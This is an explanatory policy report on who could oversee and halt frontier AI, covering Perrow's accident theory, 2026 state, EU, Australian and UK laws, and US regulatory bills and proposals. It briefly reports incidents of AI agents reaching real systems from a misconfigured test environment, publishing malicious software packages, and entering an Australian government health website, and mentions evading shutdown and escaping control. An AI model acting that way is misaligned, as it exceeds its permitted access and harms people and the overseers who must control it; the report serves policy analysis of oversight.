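A government that solved all these legal problems and gained full authority over the labs would still have to decide who should act when something goes wrong. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that this question has no good answer for some technologies.

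Perrow began with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, so the operators believed the valve was shut. Cooling water escaped, but other instruments led them to think the reactor had too much, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each failure was small, and nobody had foreseen their combined effect.

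From cases like this, Perrow identified two features of a system. The first is how its parts interact. In a complex system, a fault in one part can affect another in ways the designers didn't expect and the operators can't see. The second is how tightly the parts are coupled. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with no time to stop and think.

Complexity favours local control because only people close to the equipment can notice when something odd is happening, and they need freedom to investigate and improvise. Tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so it favours central control, in which someone plans the response beforehand and everyone else carries it out immediately. The table shows how Perrow matched systems with forms of control.

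| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Post offices and most factories: either form works | Dams and railways: central control |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities and research firms: local control | Nuclear and chemical plants: both forms at once |

Perrow thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need operators who obey instantly but also question what they see. He thought an organisation couldn't train people to do both, so serious accidents in these systems were inevitable, or "normal". He concluded that some technologies, including nuclear power, weren't worth keeping.

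AI research began in Perrow's box for universities and research firms, and the agents of 2026 have probably moved it into the worst one. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, describes two of the year's incidents. In one, Anthropic had told its models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the open internet, and the models reached real systems. Neither the instruction nor the connection would have done much harm without the other, which is the sort of interaction Perrow had in mind. In the other incident, more than 2,000 malicious packages, which researchers attributed to a swarm of OpenAI agents, appeared on RubyGems, a public library of software that programmers use in their own products. Software can spread from such a library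 before officials have time to arrange a call.

The ThoughtSpot executive argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented either incident, and that companies should instead know which passwords and network paths an agent can use, so they can cut off one agent without disturbing everything else. This is a good case for local control, but it does little for people affected by someone else's agent. They can't revoke its access, and may need an authority that can order its owner to act.

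Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, thought that Perrow had given up too soon. From the mid-1980s, they studied what they called high-reliability organisations, among them air traffic control, an electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Serious accidents were rare on the carriers, even though jets landed about a minute apart on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel, weapons and very young sailors, many of whom left the ship within a couple of years.

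The researchers found that authority on a carrier changed with the situation. In quiet periods, people followed rank. During busy flying, they deferred to whoever knew most about the problem, and a senior officer might take directions from a junior sailor. For certain emergencies, the crew had rehearsed a fixed response, and everyone went straight to an assigned role. Even the lowest-ranking person on deck could halt a landing if they saw something wrong. The same crew used central and local control at different moments and had practised switching between them.

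Perrow's supporters replied that a pilot who can't land can fly round and try again, so a carrier has more slack than it seems to. They also pointed out that the Berkeley group had picked organisations with good records, which can show that such safety is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied another disciplined military organisation, the one that handled US nuclear weapons. He found a disturbing number of near-accidents and people with good reasons to keep quiet about them, and he mostly agreed with Perrow.

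Aircraft carriers also have advantages that an AI authority would lack. Everyone aboard works for one employer with one aim, repeats the same operation thousands of times, and doesn't have to make a profit. Rival labs under several governments couldn't easily build the trust that a crew develops under these conditions.

The rule about halting a landing might still transfer. Engineers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so if they halt a run because of a false alarm, they can usually resume from the last copy and lose only a few hours' work. A halt of several months would be much more disruptive. A sensible arrangement might let many people, including a lab's own engineers and an embedded evaluator, stop a run briefly, but leave the central authority to decide whether it may restart. The people nearest the problem could then act on what they saw, and officials who answer to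 the public would decide whether to impose a long halt.

### One model in America

A central authority would also have to fit in with governments that already have AI laws or soon will. Suppose a company in San Francisco finishes training a very large model at the end of 2026 and starts selling it worldwide early in 2027.

The first authorities a central overseer would encounter are American states. According to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. These laws mostly give states ways to inspect labs, and none lets a state official switch off an AI system.

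Even where the laws are similar, their deadlines differ. After a serious but not immediately threatening incident, the company would have 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York. It would probably write one report and send it to both states by the earlier deadline. This is inconvenient for the company's lawyers, but it hardly creates conflicting duties.

The federal government could override much of this. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would bar states from imposing their own duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand. The choice matters for central oversight because the first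 version could remove the states' powers before a federal authority was ready to use its own.

Washington has also influenced states without ordering them to act. In February 2026, a White House office wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but then died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may now move faster than Congress, since the November elections gave Democrats full control of six more states.

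### The same model in Europe

The AI Act applies when the company offers its model in the European Union. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, could pose a "systemic risk". The company must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine the model or appoint experts to do so, and require the company to fix a serious risk. It can also require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with annual sales of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The company can challenge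 a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The European Commission can order a model's withdrawal, a power TechRadar leaves out when it presents European law as continuous monitoring with no emergency stop. TechRadar's description does fit the company's own duties. Of the authorities discussed here, the Commission comes closest to being able to stop a released model, but its reach depends largely on the European market. The company could fully comply with a withdrawal order and still sell the model in Texas or use it in San Francisco to build the next one.

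### Harm in a country with no lab

Market power doesn't protect a country from an AI model that enters its systems without permission. In September 2026, Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website, including a portal that provides statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Mayger (2026) reports in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the information it reached wasn't sensitive personal data. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

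The harm, a damaged website, was small, but it put Australia in an awkward position. OpenAI controlled the agent and the records of what it had done, and decided when to tell anyone. Australia had no AI regulator, and ordinary hacking offences didn't fit well either, since they generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI had to choose the target.

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would legislate safety and security requirements for frontier AI companies. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies that want to operate in Australia would have to keep their systems secure through development and deployment, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and follow new standards as they appear. They would also have to allow independent evaluation and quickly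 report incidents to the government. A new regulator would enforce these rules with "significant penalties". The government hasn't yet published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of a frontier company.

On the same day, it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One is to consider mandatory, time-limited reports on misbehaving agents. Another, as Mayger reports, is a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that creates a model and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop it from doing harm. Such an offence would not depend on who intended the harm. Australia would still have to obtain the evidence from the United States, and perhaps extradite the defendants.

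The review also raised the concern that companies may keep quiet about near misses if the government can use their reports to prosecute them. A parliamentary committee has recommended "limited use" protections, which would restrict how officials could use information that a company volunteers, and the government has agreed to explore something similar. However, Australian protections wouldn't bind prosecutors in California or officials in Brussels, who might use what a lab told the Australian government as evidence against it.

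### Britain's three answers

British politicians have disagreed about how far a country without a leading lab can go. Narayan said at his party's conference in late September that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese reports. But on 19 October, the government proposed an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to find out how AI incidents happen so that they don't happen again, and that later regulations will set out the details.

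Smith sees a much broader power. If a British energy company or data centre used an American model, the developer could count as a critical supplier. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems and punish it for refusing, wherever it was based. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC, thinks the new clause does too little. Miller describes it as a power to gather information after someone has lost oversight or control of an AI agent, and notes that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When Chi Onwurah, an MP, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with one.

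Both readings may be right, since the clause could cover a very large number of companies and still let ministers do little more than inspect them. It doesn't let ministers block a model. Lord Clement-Jones proposed such a power, but the government rejected it, arguing that blocking a model in Britain wouldn't prevent anyone from building or misusing it abroad.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to go further. Its report of 18 November lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to halt deployment. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee proposes a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services. But the committee also observes that firms in the United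 States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models. A British regulator could keep the San Francisco company's model out of British offices, but to pause its training, the regulator would need American help or a large enough threat to the company's British sales.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has emphasised international agreement. On 30 November, he told MPs that countries must agree urgently to keep humans in control of AI, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises to pass the cyber bill and asks companies to be transparent, but it doesn't promise a frontier AI law or say that such a law must wait for the compact. The summit meant to approve the compact is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global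 AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, so if ministers wait for it, Britain will go through at least another year of new models without a stop power.

### When two orders collide

By early December 2026, the San Francisco company would face this collection of powers:

| Authority | Status | Main power over the company |
|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 2026 | Inspect, mostly through reports |
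| New York | In force from January 2027 | Inspect, mostly through reports |
| Illinois | Audits from 2028 | Inspect, through independent auditors |
| European Commission | Enforcing since August 2026 | Inspect, and stop sales in the EU |
| Australia | Announced, not yet drafted | Inspect, with penalties |
| UK | Clause in a bill | Inspect, mainly after incidents |

Most of the requirements that different governments place on an AI company overlap without conflicting. If one government is stricter than another, the company can follow the stricter rule everywhere or behave differently in each market. It has serious difficulty only when one government requires what another forbids.

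Labs have already come close to facing conflicting government demands over testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. Britain's AISI had resumed its tests by October, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. During the block, labs could comply with Washington without breaking British law because they had given AISI access voluntarily. Australia plans to make independent evaluation a legal duty. If Washington imposed another block after that duty took effect, and Australia insisted on its own evaluator, a lab would have to disobey one government or leave the Australian market. Australia could avoid the conflict by accepting tests from an American body, but it would then be relying on the country whose company it wanted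 to check.

An emergency could produce a sharper conflict. For example, agents running on the company's model might get into a hospital network in Sydney. California, if it had adopted its proposed shutdown power, might order the company to switch them off immediately. Australian investigators might want a few kept running under close watch to find out which other systems they had entered. Both orders would be reasonable, but the company couldn't fully obey both. Two military officers with this disagreement could take it to a superior, and the Coast Guard's coordinator could settle one between BP and a state. No official has authority over both California and Australia, so the company would probably obey whichever government could send officers to its data centre.

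## Which single national authorities have been proposed?

A national authority could give one set of orders to every lab in its own country, though it couldn't settle a dispute between California and Australia. The most detailed designs are for the United States, and most of them date from the summer of 2026. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance in June. Members of Congress followed with bills in July and September.

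Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares the views of Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. All three want outsiders to test frontier models before they are released to the public. They disagree about who should decide whether a lab can release a model that the testers think is dangerous.

### Testing without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the US federal government build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement with the labs. Congress would make CAISI permanent and fund it. Once the office had enough skilled staff, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release.

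CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes. The lab would publish the findings, explain its response and decide for itself whether to go ahead. CAISI couldn't approve or stop anything, so a lab would have no decision to appeal.

The plan also sets a deadline. If CAISI didn't finish an evaluation in time because it lacked people or hardware, the lab could release the model without penalty. An underfunded CAISI therefore wouldn't delay releases, and the public might get models that no official had finished testing. OpenAI replies that a new office needs time to gain expertise and credibility, and that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". The worry about a slow new office is reasonable, but Congress could address it by allowing a short extension instead of automatic permission.

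CAISI's own evaluations would cover only releases. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine labs' powerful internal deployments, security and progress toward recursive self-improvement, and report to CAISI, which would advise policymakers. OpenAI writes that decisions about the pace of AI shouldn't be left to any one company, yet under its plan each company would still decide on its own releases. The strongest pressure on a lab might be commercial, since federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that hadn't been through a recognised evaluation.

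### An industry body with a government supervisor

On 14 July, Hassabis called for a new industry-funded organisation to oversee frontier AI. This Frontier AI Standards Body would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Google had proposed a similar body, called a FARO, in June.

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. Brokers must belong to it and follow its rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and can change those rules. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

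*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes how Google's version would work. Labs would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had proved itself. The body would start with the power to inspect models and might later gain the power to approve them, though only at release. A lab could train a model and use it internally for months before the 30 days began.

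A few days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a related plan, which White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing. According to Thomas's summary of that report, the plan would create an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. Thomas notes that the SEC has unmatched experience of supervising such bodies, but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor around CAISI's testing team instead.

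These proposals leave out many details, so Thomas suggests his own. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, as at FINRA, which has 12 public seats and 10 industry seats. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so that no single lab could threaten its budget. A lab that lost a case could appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency, and finally to a federal court. Thomas's plan goes further than Google's by including tests of models that a lab uses only internally.

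The obvious objection is that the companies would pay their own examiners. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment, but would use only outside money to define what counts as safe. Thomas replies that the supervisor could write a rule itself if the industry's body failed to, and that labs want their rivals to face scrutiny. The supervisor's power to write rules is the better safeguard, because a lab that gains from scrutiny of its rivals may want strict rules for them whether or not the rules make anyone safer.

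Thomas also has a political reason for preferring a private board. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. The president couldn't remove the members of a private board, although the agency supervising it would still answer to the White House.

### An agency that can refuse

Amodei wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release. He compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each type of airliner before airlines can fly it and can ground the type later. In March 2019, for example, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people.

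By November, Amodei was also asking for powers to block training and internal use, which would let the agency act well before release. Axios describes the blocking power but not what evidence the agency would need, who would fund the agency or where a lab could appeal. Without those details, it's hard to judge whether the agency would protect the public well or just give one administration great influence over the labs.

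The Trump administration has resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" (the FDA is the US agency that approves medicines) because it fears losing ground to China. Amodei responds that the rules would cover only a small class of models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so most of the industry would carry on as before. Hassabis and Altman broadly agree.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has set out a more detailed design for a strong federal regulator. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover labs that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would set minimum standards for the safety framework that each lab publishes. It could tighten the standards at each review but couldn't lower the level of safety they require.

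Government examiners would then check whether the lab follows its own framework and whether that framework is good enough. This follows the practice of the Federal Reserve, which assigns standing teams of supervisors to the largest banks. Labs would also report every quarter on how much of their research is now done by AI, and would report any important change within four business days. ARI counts internal use as deployment, so the same standards would apply before any customer saw the model.

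In an emergency, named senior officials could halt training, internal use or release. They could also recall a model or order specific fixes, which begins to direct a lab rather than only stop it. An order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force during a quick court review, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

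Most halts wouldn't need this emergency power, because each lab's framework would have to state in advance the conditions for stopping. ARI also proposes that if the regulator and a lab disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the work should stop until they resolve the dispute. This rule may matter more than the emergency power, because uncertainty would count against the lab. A cautious examiner who remained unconvinced could delay a good model for a long time.

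### Size tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Two U.S. House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have turned some of these ideas into a bill. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, who would write the detailed rules, receive reports and license private verifiers.

The act counts any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a lab can't avoid the threshold by moving computation from pretraining to post-training. A lab's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years then determine its tier, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

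| Tier | Size over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

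A lab has to meet both financial tests to reach a higher tier. A lab that raised $20 billion from investors to train models only for internal use, and sold almost nothing, would stay in the lowest tier. The internal-risk reports and licensed verifiers wouldn't apply to it, even though it might need them most.

The act would require a large lab to register before developing or operating a frontier model, but registering would only involve paying a fee and filing details such as the lab's owners and contacts. Officials would have powers to inspect and to stop work, but they wouldn't assess a model's safety or approve it before the lab trained or released it.

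### Private verifiers with a direct line to the secretary

The licensed verifiers, which the act calls independent verification organisations, would do most of the close inspection. A very large lab would choose one and give it access to records, staff and systems. The verifier would report to the lab and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months, and would cover the lab's internal use as well as its products.

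Under the act's unusual standard, a lab would pass if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions if one expected the model to cure diseases and the other expected only a better office assistant. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of frontier assessment even for measuring the risks. The act would have verifiers estimate the benefits too.

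If a verifier finds a weakness, the lab has 14 days to explain what it will do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The under secretary sees the result and can demand an extra assessment at any time. The act sets fines of up to $1 million a day for a lab that fails to hire a verifier or respond to the verifier's report, but it sets no fine for declining the recommended fix, though later regulations might add one.

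A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can order a halt, which the verifier has no power to do itself.

### Up to 45 days before a judge

The secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary, who couldn't block the order. The order could cover a whole model or only some users or purposes, and could let work continue if the lab added particular safeguards.

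A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control. "Imminent" means that this risk is "present or impending". A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so a secretary who wanted to act early, or to punish a company, could probably do so under this definition.

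The secretary can issue a provisional order before making a full finding. Suppose the secretary served one on 1 March. The lab would normally have received a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close. The order would take effect on delivery. The lab would have until 11 March to request a hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the secretary would have to justify the order. If the lab waited until the last day, the decision might not come until 10 April. The provisional order would expire on 15 April unless the secretary replaced it with a final order, which could last another 90 days, until mid-July. The secretary could then renew the final order with a new finding.

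No judge could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the secretary let the provisional order expire instead, a lab could lose 45 days of work without an ordinary court ever examining the evidence. The secretary couldn't impose the same halt again without materially different facts, but one halt might be enough to make a company lose a close race.

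After a final order, the lab could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to set a timetable within ten days, and the order would normally stay in force during the case. To win, the lab would have to show that the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) emphasises the limits on the secretary, who must state the reasons for an order and lift it once the danger has passed. Congress would also receive a copy of each order. These limits help, but the hearing officer could be someone the secretary chose. ARI's design seems better on this point because it would halt a lab just as quickly but make the government go to court within three days.

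The emergency power would reach further than some others because an order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped a lab break it, which could include a cloud company that kept a training run going. The order would cover altered copies of the model and, unless the secretary decided otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. Breaking it could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so deliberately could face up to ten years in prison.

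The act would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as the Commerce Department did with an Anthropic model in June. A determined administration might still restrict a model by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

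### An office with hardly any office

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the act creates the under secretary in a single line of its definitions, with no appropriation and no special powers to hire technical staff. Fees from large labs would cover only the registration system. The under secretary would still have 180 days to write three sets of complicated rules. An earlier draft from June would at least have established CAISI in law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*.

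The LessWrong post also criticises the thresholds, because the under secretary could raise them but never lower them. If better methods let a lab build a dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, the model would fall outside the act, and only Congress could change that. The sponsors' summary describes the rule-making power as "narrow" and the adjustable thresholds as a way to reach the developers whose work is dangerous. This description addresses companies' fear of an expanding bureaucracy, but not the concern that the act will miss a smaller and more efficient lab.

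Even the sponsors' possible allies disagree about the act's limits on state AI laws. When an earlier draft included federal pre-emption, the Republican congressman Chip Roy called the idea a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan's office says the clause applies only to subjects the act covers, such as audits and incident reports. A state emergency shutdown power like California's isn't clearly among them, so it might survive, and a lab could then receive stop orders from two governments.

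### A pause until there is a department

Under the FRONTIER Act, labs can keep training until an official finds a reason to stop them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would instead pause advanced AI development immediately and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The pause would last until the department had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, labs would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

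Congress itself would therefore issue the first stop order, and the order would apply to every lab at once. No official would have to show that a particular training run was dangerous. But if the department took three years to open, or a later Congress refused to fund it, the temporary pause could last for years without anyone voting to extend it.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor could have argued that some existing models already met that definition. When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, they described superintelligence as AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce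 Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its other abilities.

The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. These powers go beyond inspection and approval because officials would direct changes to a lab's models. Casar added that the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. The permits Wilkins described would also let officials decide which advanced work could begin.

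An individual who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Neither of the sponsors' summaries covers who would pay for the department or how a lab could appeal, a serious omission given such severe penalties.

The main argument against the bill is that American labs would stop while Chinese ones continued. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. But it would pause American labs before any such agreement existed, so much would depend on how well the export controls worked. The sponsors also argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes earlier commitments by Meta,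 OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind. Some lab employees agree, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who told the Associated Press that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence.

### Who would do the examining?

All of these designs need people who can tell whether a frontier model is dangerous, but there are few such people and most work for the labs. Nguyen and colleagues expect this talent to be the scarcest resource, and argue that no institution, public or private, has yet carried out frontier evaluation at scale. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, far more than a normal government salary.

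The FRONTIER Act could make the shortage worse, because a verifier must show that it is independent from the AI industry. The rule is sensible, but most people with the right experience got it in that industry. The act also delays a lab's duty to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin, and the secretary would not get the warnings that are supposed to prompt emergency orders.

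To make the work attractive, the act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. This should encourage more organisations to apply, but it also removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful. Congress's auditors would report on the market every year, which would at least reveal any shortage of verifiers.

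ARI doubts that private verifiers are ready and thinks a healthy market for them may never develop. It proposes starting with government examiners alone. In the second phase, an accredited private verifier would work alongside them. In the third, each lab would have two private verifiers, one chosen by the lab and one assigned by the government. The government examiners would always keep a share of the work so that they could check the private firms.

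This plan would still need a lot of people. ARI lists five areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. Two examinations in each area would mean ten per lab, or 50 to 100 per cycle if there are five to ten American labs, as Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate. ARI admits that the government probably couldn't sustain that volume alone, though it expects the government to keep the necessary expertise.

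OpenAI would give grants to new assessment organisations and have them use AI to help with reviews. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in return for public service, together with careers that don't end in a job at a lab. Thomas would use industry money to pay market salaries. This is probably the fastest way to hire good people, and it is the best argument for a FINRA-style body. But none of these measures would produce hundreds of experienced examiners within a year. In the meantime, a shortage of examiners would delay releases under the Sanders-Casar bill, whereas OpenAI's plan would let labs release models that CAISI hadn't finished evaluating.

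### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space and Technology Committee on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of 9 September, when the bill had six sponsors, three from each party. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to fast-track pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

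The Los Angeles Times reported that the Sanders-Casar bill had little chance of passing from the start, because Republicans controlled Congress and had struggled to agree on much milder rules. If either bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trahan's later outline would let stricter state laws stand, which suggests that a new FRONTIER Act might be rather different.

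| Design | Who decides | What triggers action | Powers and stages reached | Who pays | How a lab appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's agency | Federal agency | Not described | Block release; from November, also training and internal use | Not described | Not described |
| Google and Hassabis | Industry body under federal supervision | Planned release | Inspect, later approve: release only | Industry | Not described; Thomas suggests the board, supervisor, then court |
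| White House plan | FINRA-style regulator under the SEC | Not reported | Not reported | Industry, if it follows FINRA | SEC, then court, if it follows FINRA |
| OpenAI | The lab, after CAISI's advice | Planned release; periodic reviews | Inspect: release and internal use | Congress funds CAISI; labs hire auditors | No block to appeal |
| ARI | Federal regulator | Failure to meet standards, or imminent severe harm | Inspect, stop and partly direct: training, internal use and release | Federal government | Government must go to court within 72 hours |
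| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Inspect and stop: training, internal use and release | Labs pay for audits and registration; no appropriation for the office | Commerce hearing, then court after a final order |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Congress, then a new department | Any advanced AI development | Approve, stop and direct: training, internal use and release | Not stated in the summaries | Not stated in the summaries |

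## How could one authority watch and stop a training run?

The American bills and proposals focus on who may halt a training run and on what grounds. An official with that power would also have to find out about the run, judge how dangerous it is and reach someone who can stop it. Suppose a lab plans to train its next model on 100,000 chips in a single data centre, starting in January.

### Notice of the run

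No federal law requires the lab to tell the US government about this plan, though for about a year it would have had to. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on the training and security of their most powerful models. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, trace the order's legal basis to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department was demanding reports by the end of January 2024, but published almost nothing about what it asked for. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Bullock and colleagues think a full system for licensing training runs would almost certainly have needed new legislation anyway.

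*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes requirements that become stricter as models become more dangerous. A lab would at first only have to tell the government about a planned run, then also submit a risk assessment, and eventually also wait for permission, as companies already do before launching a rocket. The lab's plan for the run would cover the abilities it expects the model to gain, how it will protect the weights from theft, and the tests it will carry out during training. The paper argues that this would add little work because labs already plan such expensive runs carefully. That is probably true of the paperwork, but waiting for permission could cost far more if the chips stood idle.

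### Counting the computation

Many rules rely on a compute threshold because a lab knows before training how many chips it will use and for how long. Officials would rather regulate a model by what it can do, but often nobody knows that until training is over. A common threshold is 10^26 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

A modern AI chip can do about 10^15 of these operations a second. In a large cluster, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from other chips, so the lab might achieve 40 percent of that speed, a share known as utilisation. The calculation is short:

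- 100,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The run would pass the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 before the end of its third day.

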